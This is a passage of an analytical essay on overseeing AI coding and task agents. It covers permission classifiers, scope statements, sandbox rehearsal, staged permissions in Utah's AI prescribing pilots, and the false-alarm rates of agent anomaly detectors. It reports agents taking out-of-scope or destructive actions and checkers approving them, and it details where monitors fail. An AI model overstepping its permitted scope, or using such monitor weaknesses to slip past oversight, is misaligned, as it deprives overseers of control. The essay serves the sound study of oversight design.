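Authorisation is also where the classifier is weakest. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in three products. The checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the intended scope, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of those within it. These rates are far worse than Anthropic's,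 partly because the study used deliberately vague maintenance requests that often left the permitted targets unclear.

In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as only the files in a given environment that belong to a given person and component. On those 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False blocks also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case, because the added sentences stated the exact rules the researchers used to judge the actions.

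The added sentence is an effect limit because it specifies what the agent may change but not how. Users can therefore remove much of the deviation-based control from auto mode by stating the scope of a task. When they leave the scope out, as they sometimes will, the classifier has to infer it.

### Effects that are hard to foresee

A rule about effects works only if something can identify an action's effects in time to prevent them. The text of a command may not reveal them, as with the build command that deleted a project's source code. On 682 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, Wu and colleagues found that 19.7% ended in harm with no approval system and 14.8% with auto mode, a modest improvement. Even classifying tools in advance is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's labels differed from the tools' built-in labels for 118 of 481 tools.

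Wu and colleagues address this by running the command first and judging it afterwards. Their system snapshots the sandbox, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If that model rejects the changes, the system restores the snapshot. On the same 682 tasks, the harm rate fell to 6.7%.

They also tested whether predicting effects would work as well as observing them, using the 102 tasks with destructive tools and a harmless twin of each. When the model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it received a report of the actual effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Uncertainty about effects thus caused enough false positives to make an agent nearly useless, and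 observing the effects removed almost all of them. The system added about half a second to the running time of each command it allowed.

Rehearsal works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, because restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or a payment. To prevent harmful effects outside the sandbox, an organisation can withhold the means to act. The software developer Simon Willison generally prefers this approach. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Withholding payment credentials from an agent prevents mistaken payments even if a classifier misses them, but it also prevents correct ones.

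### Small effects that add up

A limit on each action can still allow a large total effect. An agent that may delete up to 100 rows at a time can delete 20,000 rows in 200 actions. Reversible changes can also become hard to reverse once other people rely on them. If the agent changes the layout of a sales table on Monday and another team rewrites its reports to match on Tuesday, restoring the old layout would break the reports.

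One remedy is to review the combined result before it takes effect. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting for his review. He could judge each change as a whole without following the steps that led to it. But such a review comes too late for effects the agent has already had elsewhere, such as spending money or sending messages.

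An organisation can cap the total effect of an agent's actions, for instance by limiting a session to 1,000 deleted rows or $50 of spending. A cap applies whatever method the agent uses, but it will sometimes stop legitimate work, such as a clean-up that needs to delete 20,000 rows.

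## The case for widening the permitted procedures in stages

A limit that is necessary in an agent's first week may be too strict a year later. Supporters of a staged approach would start with few permitted procedures, state in advance what evidence would justify adding more, and add them when that evidence arrives.

On the data job, an engineer might at first have to approve every action, even a restart. After 300 harmless restarts, the company could let the agent restart the job without approval. An engineer would still have to approve corrections to the configuration, but each harmless correction would count towards letting the agent make them on its own. Deviations that people keep approving would then become known procedures, and most of the lost usefulness would come early.

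### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying this approach in medicine. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, using photographs of their face and their answers to health questions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The company says its system can select only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

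In the first stage described in ASCO's article, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions itself for another 500 patients, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering "approximately 500" patients after the first 100, though in other accounts it ends at the 500th patient overall.

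According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company running the AI can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the AI block a request or pass it to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

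The difference between the two descriptions matters because the reviewers' findings can stop control from loosening only if the loosening depends on performance rather than on a fixed number of patients. Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion refills psychiatric prescriptions, uses both criteria. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before they go out, and over 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

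These stages loosen the review, but at the end of the year Nolla's AI will still be choosing from the same approved list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to keep to the methods in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, which would widen what the AI is permitted to do.

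### What a run of harmless cases can prove

The calculation for the 300 harmless database restores also works for patients. If each case does harm with the same probability p, independently of the others, the 95% upper bound on p after n harmless cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

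| Harmless cases in a row | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but 100 harmless cases are weak evidence of that. An AI that harmed 2% of patients would still have a 13% chance of harming none of the first 100.

A single harmful case raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A company with one harmful case would need about 790 cases in total to reach the 0.6% bound it would have had after 500 harmless ones.

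Utah's thresholds are based on how often physicians agree with the AI, which is only loosely related to harm. A physician may prefer a different cream when both would work, or may agree with a prescription that turns out badly. Agreement rates are also uncertain in small samples. Legion's AI could pass its first threshold with four disagreements in 250 requests, and its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

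### What the count leaves out

Counting works poorly for rare, severe harms. If a treatment seriously injured one patient in 10,000, a trial of 500 patients would have a 95% chance of seeing no injuries. Utah mainly deals with this by excluding the most dangerous cases. Its AI office is less willing to test uses whose possible harms are greater or harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far.

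Utah has also used clinical judgement where counts could not help. In a pilot run by the company Doctronic, an AI refills about 190 common medications. In response to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and screening patients for signs of bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners.

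Reviewers also miss some harmful prescriptions. If they notice only half of them, the upper bound on the rate of harm after n cases with none noticed is 6/n instead of 3/n, or 1.2% after 500 cases. Sampling weakens the check further. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of them harmful, and a physician reviews a random 100, there is about a 35% chance that the sample includes none of the ten.

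The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so it is unreliable for new kinds of case. A record built on adults, for example, is weak evidence about 13-year-olds. Doctronic's agreement originally let its AI advance after 250 refills in total, so a drug group with only five refills could have advanced too. Even if all five were harmless, a harm rate as high as 45% would still be plausible in that group. The state changed the rule to require 250 refills within each group. This requires many more reviews, but if all 250 are harmless, it lowers the bound for each group to 1.2%.

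Results from before a launch may not carry over either. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that, in Doctronic's data, its AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in live use, physicians agreed with the AI's renewal decisions 91% of the time, and 97% after a second physician's review. Nolla's figure from before its pilot is just over 96%, so even a small drop would take it below the state's 95% threshold.

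### Which permissions can earn enough evidence

A clinic that handles 1,000 refills a month would reach Legion's 1,250 cases in about five weeks. A company whose overnight job fails once a month would need more than a century to collect as many repairs. Staged permission therefore suits frequent work and helps least with novel solutions, which an agent may need only once.

The company can speed this up by counting a broader class of actions. The correction to the configuration line may never recur, but the agent might make 300 different edits to configuration files in a year. If all were harmless, the company could permit such edits in general. But a broader class contains less similar actions. An edit that changes a timeout would count the same as one that redirects output to a shared table, although only the redirection could damage another team's data. A sensible class would be defined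 by what the edits do, and might include only those that don't change where a job writes.

### How users of a coding agent loosen control

Individual users also loosen control as they gain experience, usually without setting a threshold first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

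More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic suggests that users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

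A sceptic can read the same figures as a decline in oversight. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and an interruption may come too late to prevent damage. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

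The data don't show which reading is right. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions however closely anyone is watching. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the shift may only reflect people discovering the setting for automatic approval. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. The two trends are averages across users, so they don't show that the people who approved everything automatically also interrupted more.

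Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. But the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a human who wasn't there, which inflates both figures. The figures also leave out any review of the finished work by a customer's staff, because Anthropic can't see it.

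To choose between these interpretations, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions each group of users stops, which approval and interruption rates don't measure. The study therefore supports the claim that people give agents more freedom as they become more experienced users, but not the claim that their experience justifies the extra freedom.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

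In Utah, a company can propose its own benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. The state publishes the agreements, so outsiders can check the thresholds. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result later, though people can still disagree about what to measure. For example, Doctronic's 91% agreement would fail a 95% threshold like Nolla's, but the 97% after a second physician's review would pass.

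Regulators can also disagree about whether a trial should be running at all. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, and the state later tightened its terms.

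The body that decides when to widen the permitted procedures may have mixed aims. Utah's AI office is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the office has started an independent review. A company faces a similar conflict if the team that wants faster repairs also decides when its agent no longer needs approval. The teams that share the customer table would bear much of the loss from a mistake, so they have a good claim to a say in that decision.

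### Whether anyone withdraws a permission

A staged scheme needs a way to withdraw permissions, because the evidence for a permission can turn out to be wrong. Utah has several ways to do this for AI prescribing. A severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review. The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Agreements expire after at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, so a company has to ask again to keep its permission.

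The state has used some of this power, removing two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from Doctronic's list. But Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every refill when the office recommended removing flecainide, so the change had little effect on the company. Withdrawing a permission is harder once patients and staff depend on it, and Utah's pilots have not yet clearly tested this.

The automatic pause also depends on someone recognising and reporting a severe event, so a slow rise in mediocre prescriptions would not trigger it. The monthly audits might catch it if the state compares the results with a threshold and acts on them.

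### Whether a new model must start again

Strictly, a run of harmless cases is evidence only about the model that produced it. A new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. But users of Claude Code don't seem to start over in building trust with each release. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic reports that the growth was smooth across model releases.

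Restarting the case count with each new model could prevent a company from ever reaching the looser stages. If it handles 100 patients a month and changes models every four months, it will never complete 500 cases with one model.

A company could instead run the new model on old cases before switching. If it chooses the same treatment as the old model for 480 of 500 past patients, the earlier reviews still apply to those 480, and physicians need to review only the other 20. This works because Nolla's AI makes one choice from a short list. It works less well for an agent that acts over many steps, because once the new model runs a different command, the old log does not contain that command's result. The company would have to rerun the task in a copy of its systems, and then resume close review of live work for as long as the new model keeps choosing different steps.

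## How many false alarms deviation-based control produces

When an agent has few permitted procedures, much of its harmless work falls outside them and sets off false alarms. If harmful actions are also rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones by a thousand to one.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the arithmetic for software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. If B is the base rate, C the share of harmful records that the detector catches and F its false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

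precision = B·C / (B·C + (1 − B)·F)

Harmless records outnumber harmful ones by about 50,000 to one, so the false-alarm rate F must be very low for true alarms to outnumber false ones. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, its precision is still 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, its precision is about 2%, even if it catches every intrusion.

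Axelsson compared these requirements with the few test results available at the time. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting them. Those that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. He saw no reason to expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

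- True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Precision: 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%

At five minutes per alarm, the company would need about 834 hours of review a day, or more than a hundred full-time reviewers. Catching all ten harmful actions would increase precision only to 0.1%. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could produce only nine false alarms a day, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million.

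The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful runs are, and that rate is uncertain for ordinary agent work. If harmful runs were as common as in the British security tests, nine in 43, a detector with the same error rates would be correct in about 96% of its alarms. At the other extreme, the first pass of Anthropic's transcript search flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, and the company has disclosed only four break-ins.

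When harm is rare, false alarms are a problem for every detector, including one that looks for harmful effects. But even a deviation-based control that recognises deviations perfectly flags all the harmless ones, so its false-positive rate can't fall below the share of harmless actions that are unfamiliar. That share can be large, as with the coffee-ordering agent that skipped a step in 4 of 17 similar cases. For the false-positive rate to be as low as nine in a million, almost none of an agent's harmless actions could be unfamiliar. Unlike a detector of harmful effects, a detector of deviations can't get below this limit by becoming more accurate. The company would have to add to the list of known procedures.

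### When to block an unfamiliar action

An alarm that is usually false may still be worth acting on if the possible harm is large enough. Let p be the chance that an unfamiliar action is harmful, H the harm it would then do, and V the value lost by blocking it if it is harmless. Blocking is better than allowing when

pH > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V / (V + H).

This is the same comparison used to decide whether to restrict an agent at all, applied to a single action. At the example's precision of 0.09%, blocking a flagged action makes sense only if the harm it could cause is more than about 1,100 times the value lost by blocking it.

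Suppose the company knows only that the data job's configuration edit is a deviation. In an earlier example, 18 of 3,018 deviations were harmful, so p is about 0.6%. Suppose also that missing the morning's sales figures would cost the company $2,000. If the edit could destroy the shared customer table and there is no recent backup, H might be $400,000. The expected harm from allowing the edit is then 0.006 × $400,000 = $2,400, and the expected loss from blocking it is 0.994 × $2,000 = $1,988, so the company should block it. With a backup from an hour ago, H might be only $20,000. The expected harm then falls to $120, so the company should allow the edit, even though it is just as unfamiliar.

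The company doesn't have to choose between blocking and allowing. It can send the edit to an engineer, who will usually approve it if it is harmless. The expected cost of review is

c + (1 − p)D + p·m·H,

where c is the cost of the engineer's time, D the cost of delaying a harmless action, and m the share of harmful actions that the engineer approves by mistake. (For simplicity, the engineer never refuses a harmless one.) Suppose that c is $50, D is $300 and m is 10%.

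| Expected cost | No recent backup | Backup from an hour ago |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the edit | $2,400 | $120 |
| Block the edit | $1,988 | $1,988 |
| Ask an engineer | $588 | $360 |

Review costs much less than blocking in both cases because it saves most of the good repairs. But with a recent backup, even review costs more than the harm it prevents. Its advantage also depends on how carefully the engineer checks the edits. Without a backup, if the engineer approved 90% of harmful edits, review would cost about $2,508, more than letting the agent proceed unchecked.

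When most alarms are false, review time and delay make up nearly all the cost. With the same engineer and a precision of 0.09%, a harmful action would have to cost more than about $430,000 for reviewing a flagged action to be better than allowing it.

The rule requires an accurate estimate of p, which is hard to make for an action nobody has seen before. Without a backup, the company should block the edit if p is 0.6% but allow it if p is 0.4%, and it would need thousands of similar cases to tell those rates apart.

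### Test scores of agent detectors

Recent detectors for agents have high precision in published tests, but researchers usually make abnormal runs about as common as normal ones.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis, the detector that compares tool calls with past runs, on two agents they built with fixed workflows. One directs patients to clinic departments, and the other files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they produced 1,300 normal runs from valid requests and 300 abnormal runs from improper requests, malicious tool responses and deliberate mismatches, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

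With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had a precision of 96.7% on the clinic agent and 93.0% on the purchasing agent. The published scores are consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent, which implies about 10 false positives for the clinic agent (3.3% of normal runs) and 21 for the purchasing agent (7%). With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the clinic agent's false-positive rate was about 36%. An agent that chooses its own steps behaves less consistently than these two, so it would probably set off more false alarms.

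Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's own agent. It caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies, which shows how many it missed but not how many false alarms it raised.

*TrajAD* describes a detector trained and tested on about 63,000 runs. Half are successful runs, and the other half are copies in which a language model inserted a fault and continued the run from that point. In about a third of the faulty runs the agent fails at its task, in another third it wastes steps, and in the rest it carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. A correct alarm may therefore mean only that the agent wasted steps. The detector's precision was 82.9% and its recall was 82.5%. If both scores refer to faulty runs, it raised false alarms on about 17% of the successful runs.

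In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested a detector on 1,000 normal runs and 836 that GPT-5 had altered by inserting one to three wrong steps, such as opening a podcast app while looking up music charts. The detector caught 91% of the altered runs with a precision of 94%, so it wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal ones. It also caught 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections of attacks and failures, but neither contained normal runs, so Advani could not measure false positives there. The detector did worse on runs of 11 or more steps than on short ones.

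Now suppose that only one run in 1,000 is abnormal. Out of 10,000 runs of the clinic agent, TraceAegis would catch about 9.6 of the 10 abnormal ones and wrongly flag about 333 of the 9,990 normal ones. Its precision would fall from 96.7% to 2.8%. The other detectors fare no better:

| Detector | Precision in the test | Abnormal runs caught | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
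| TraceAegis, clinic | 96.7% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93.0% | 93.3% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 17% | 0.5% |

Tests like these are the norm. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including these three. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how much the share can affect precision. Its detector of failed runs had a precision of at least 97% on a test set in which 87% of runs were failures. At a failure rate of 5%, the detector's precision would be 25%, and at 1% it would be 6%.

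Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors, which they trained on both harmless and hijacked runs. One of them ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

This detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that were hard to distinguish from attacks. The higher figure may be a better guide to how often novel solutions would be flagged, since they also look unusual. If so, deviation-based control would wrongly flag novel solutions, which a company would most like to keep, more often than ordinary work.

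Even a near-perfect score can be misleading. A detector that read the full text of each run flagged none of the 825 harmless runs in the main test, but it had learned phrases left behind by the method used to generate the data. On another benchmark, it did about as well as guessing.

### Why a record of normal behaviour is hard to keep

Even a detector that correctly flags unusual actions may be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. In 2010 the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that anomaly detectors treat unusual activity as malicious. A detector trained only on normal activity has no examples from which to learn which unfamiliar activity is an attack. Network traffic is also so varied that new but harmless activity appears all the time. Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training examples cover the kinds of case that will arise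 later. Abbasi and colleagues note that, according to Sommer and Paxson, this assumption doesn't hold for intrusion detection.

The problem also affects systems such as *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which blocks an agent's tool calls if they don't fit known legitimate runs. It also tracks whether each value in a call came from the user's request or from a tool's output, so it can judge more than the order of the steps. But it still needs a record that covers the legitimate work the agent will do.

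Changing the model can make that record out of date. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak data from their memory. On harmless tasks, it flagged exactly the sessions where the agent looked something up in memory before sending a message. Leaking data follows that sequence, but so does looking up a deadline and emailing it to the team. The two differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector didn't read.

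Across 13 models, the false-positive rate depended on how each model usually behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models tended to check memory before sending. A company that switched to one of these from a model that sends without checking would get many more false alarms, although its new agent might be more careful.

New tools have a similar effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of known tools from their detectors, as if a company had replaced them all. The false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for one detector and from 4.5% to 74% for another. Engineers can prevent some of these false alarms by hiding some tool names during training. When Abbasi and colleagues hid a random fifth, the second detector's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, though it still became worse at telling hijacked runs from harmless ones.

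Evidence is mixed on whether detectors perform worse on unfamiliar tasks. Abbasi and colleagues found no measurable loss, but Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found a large loss. A detector that read mainly tool names and response lengths ranked an attacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 64% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50%. The results probably differ because Zavrak's tasks used different tools, whereas the tasks in the other study shared one set of tools within each domain.

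A detector can also avoid much of the problem by learning what mistakes look like instead of which actions are familiar. In one test, the TrajAD detector did almost as well on a type of work missing from its training data as a version trained on that work. Similarly, Zavrak found that detectors that also read the content of tool calls and responses lost far less performance on unfamiliar tasks. But such detectors judge more than whether an action is a deviation, so only part of their success can be credited to deviation-based control.

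### Grouping, context and second checks

Supporters of deviation-based control can reply that nobody has to act on raw alarms, because a detector can judge whole runs instead of single actions. Suppose the million daily actions belong to 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and the ten harmful actions fall in ten different runs. One run in 1,000 is then harmful, compared with one action in 100,000. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Its precision would be about 8%, roughly 90 times as high as when judging single actions.

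Simply bundling the alarms from each run would not achieve this. If every harmless action had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 63% of runs with 100 such actions would contain at least one flag. Bundling works better when false alarms cluster, for instance when one unfamiliar tool causes all the flags in a run. Judging a whole run also means waiting until it ends. The detectors tested by Zavrak and by Abbasi and colleagues examine finished sessions, so they can reveal harm but can't block it.

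Context can help a detector judge individual cases. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested AI monitors that decide whether an agent made a choice its user should hear about. Each monitor worked first from raw inputs, then with a method that bases its judgement on evidence of what the agent did. With this method, GLM-5.3's false-positive rate fell from 24% to 16%, from 24% to 12% and from 36% to 16% on three benchmarks, and the model also caught more of the choices users should hear about.

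This helps, but far too little for rare events. If 1% of runs contained such a choice, the 12% rate would raise precision from about 3% to 6%. On one benchmark, another monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, still flagged 84% of the runs that needed no disclosure. Each of these rates comes from only 50 runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

In theory, a second check can do much more. In the example of the million single actions, suppose each further check examines only what the previous one flagged, keeps 90% of the true alarms and removes 99% of the false ones.

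| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two checks | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three checks | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Three checks would make most alarms true, though the company would miss about 27% of harmful actions instead of 10%. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless action that looks strange to one detector may well look strange to the next. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models flagged many harmless activities as attacks, apparently because they reacted to unusual names and high volumes of activity. An anomaly detector would often flag the same things. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second check cut false positives by a factor of about 21, compared with 100 in the calculation.

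Checks that consider meaning can still produce far fewer false alarms than simple rules. In *StepShield* (2026), a set of pattern-matching rules wrongly flagged 78% of harmless runs, while a language model wrongly flagged 5.6% and caught 95.4% of the harmful ones. In that test, 8.1% of all runs were harmful, and about 60% of the runs the model flagged were harmful. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only 1.7% of flagged runs would be harmful at the same error rates.

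Using a more capable model as the checker doesn't reliably reduce false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues ran the same monitoring instructions on Llama 3.3 70B and on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. On one benchmark, the false-positive rate fell from 17.3% to 3.8%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, that would raise precision, the share of alarms that are correct, from about 10% to 32%. On another benchmark, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to 31%.

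There is little evidence from working security teams. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies of ways to filter, rank and combine alerts, only a small share of which had tested a method in a working operation. They think Axelsson's constraint is still a main cause of alert fatigue, and cite one security operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

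A company can also start from the number of alarms its staff can handle, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends, and set the detector's threshold to match. In the million-action example, a team that can review 120 alarms a day could keep up with the roughly 108 that remain after two checks. About 100 of those would be false, and the team would miss about two of the ten harmful actions.

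## What false alarms do to the people who review them

Limiting alarms to the number that staff have time to review helps only if reviewers can still recognise a harmful action after dozens of harmless ones. Most of the evidence from real workplaces is about security analysts, who have had this problem for decades. More recently, Anthropic tested how well people review a coding agent's commands.

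### How an analyst handles an alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that reviews alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Its software collects logs and alerts from many tools. Ndichu and colleagues describe three tiers of staff. First-tier analysts decide which alerts need a closer look, second-tier analysts investigate those, and third-tier analysts search for hidden attacks and examine traces of past ones.

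Suppose an alert reports that a server has started contacting hundreds of other machines. The analyst checks whether the server is still doing so, which programs were running and whether anyone has recently changed the server, then dismisses the alert or passes it on. Often the alert doesn't contain the explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst whose team saw a huge amount of unusual network traffic. The networking staff at the next desks couldn't explain it either. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

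An engineer approving an agent's action may have the same difficulty. On the data job, a prompt asking the engineer to approve deleting the customer table would show the command, but not that other teams use the table.

### Alerts at one operations centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the nine-person security operations center (SOC) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They analysed 115 million alerts from its network monitor. The monitor produced an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022, after the SOC team had refined its rules.

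In the later period, an automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the address responsible. That left nearly 13,800 a day. If all nine staff had spent eight hours a day on these alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. The actual number of alerts was higher, because this count leaves out those from other tools.

Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted the later alerts by cause:

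| Cause of the alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even the 0.01% figure overstates how common successful attacks were, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts seem to come from a single break-in in November 2021. The attacker got in at 3:42 a.m. through a database account that had no password, then used the server to attack other machines. The first alert came two minutes later, but no analyst recognised the attack until 7:11. About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the network on five different days, and each scan raised one alert among thousands of others.

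The three-and-a-half-hour delay may have been due more to staffing than to tired analysts. The centre operates around the clock but has fewer people at night, and its staff discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m. More careful review would not have caught every attack, since four of the 11 successful attacks during the study triggered no network alert.

This is one research centre, and parts of its network are open to researchers worldwide. A company with a strict firewall would probably see fewer failed attacks. But it would still have legitimate activity that matches a rule, which was the largest category here.

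### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centers (SOCs), five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed.

The 99% in the title is one person's estimate. A lead analyst at a British company that monitors its customers' networks said that 99% of its alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

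The interviewees distinguished two kinds of harmless alarm. In a *false alarm*, a tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a *benign trigger*, a tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java that a company has to keep for an old system. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This may help explain why analysts in an earlier interview study complained about the number of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem.

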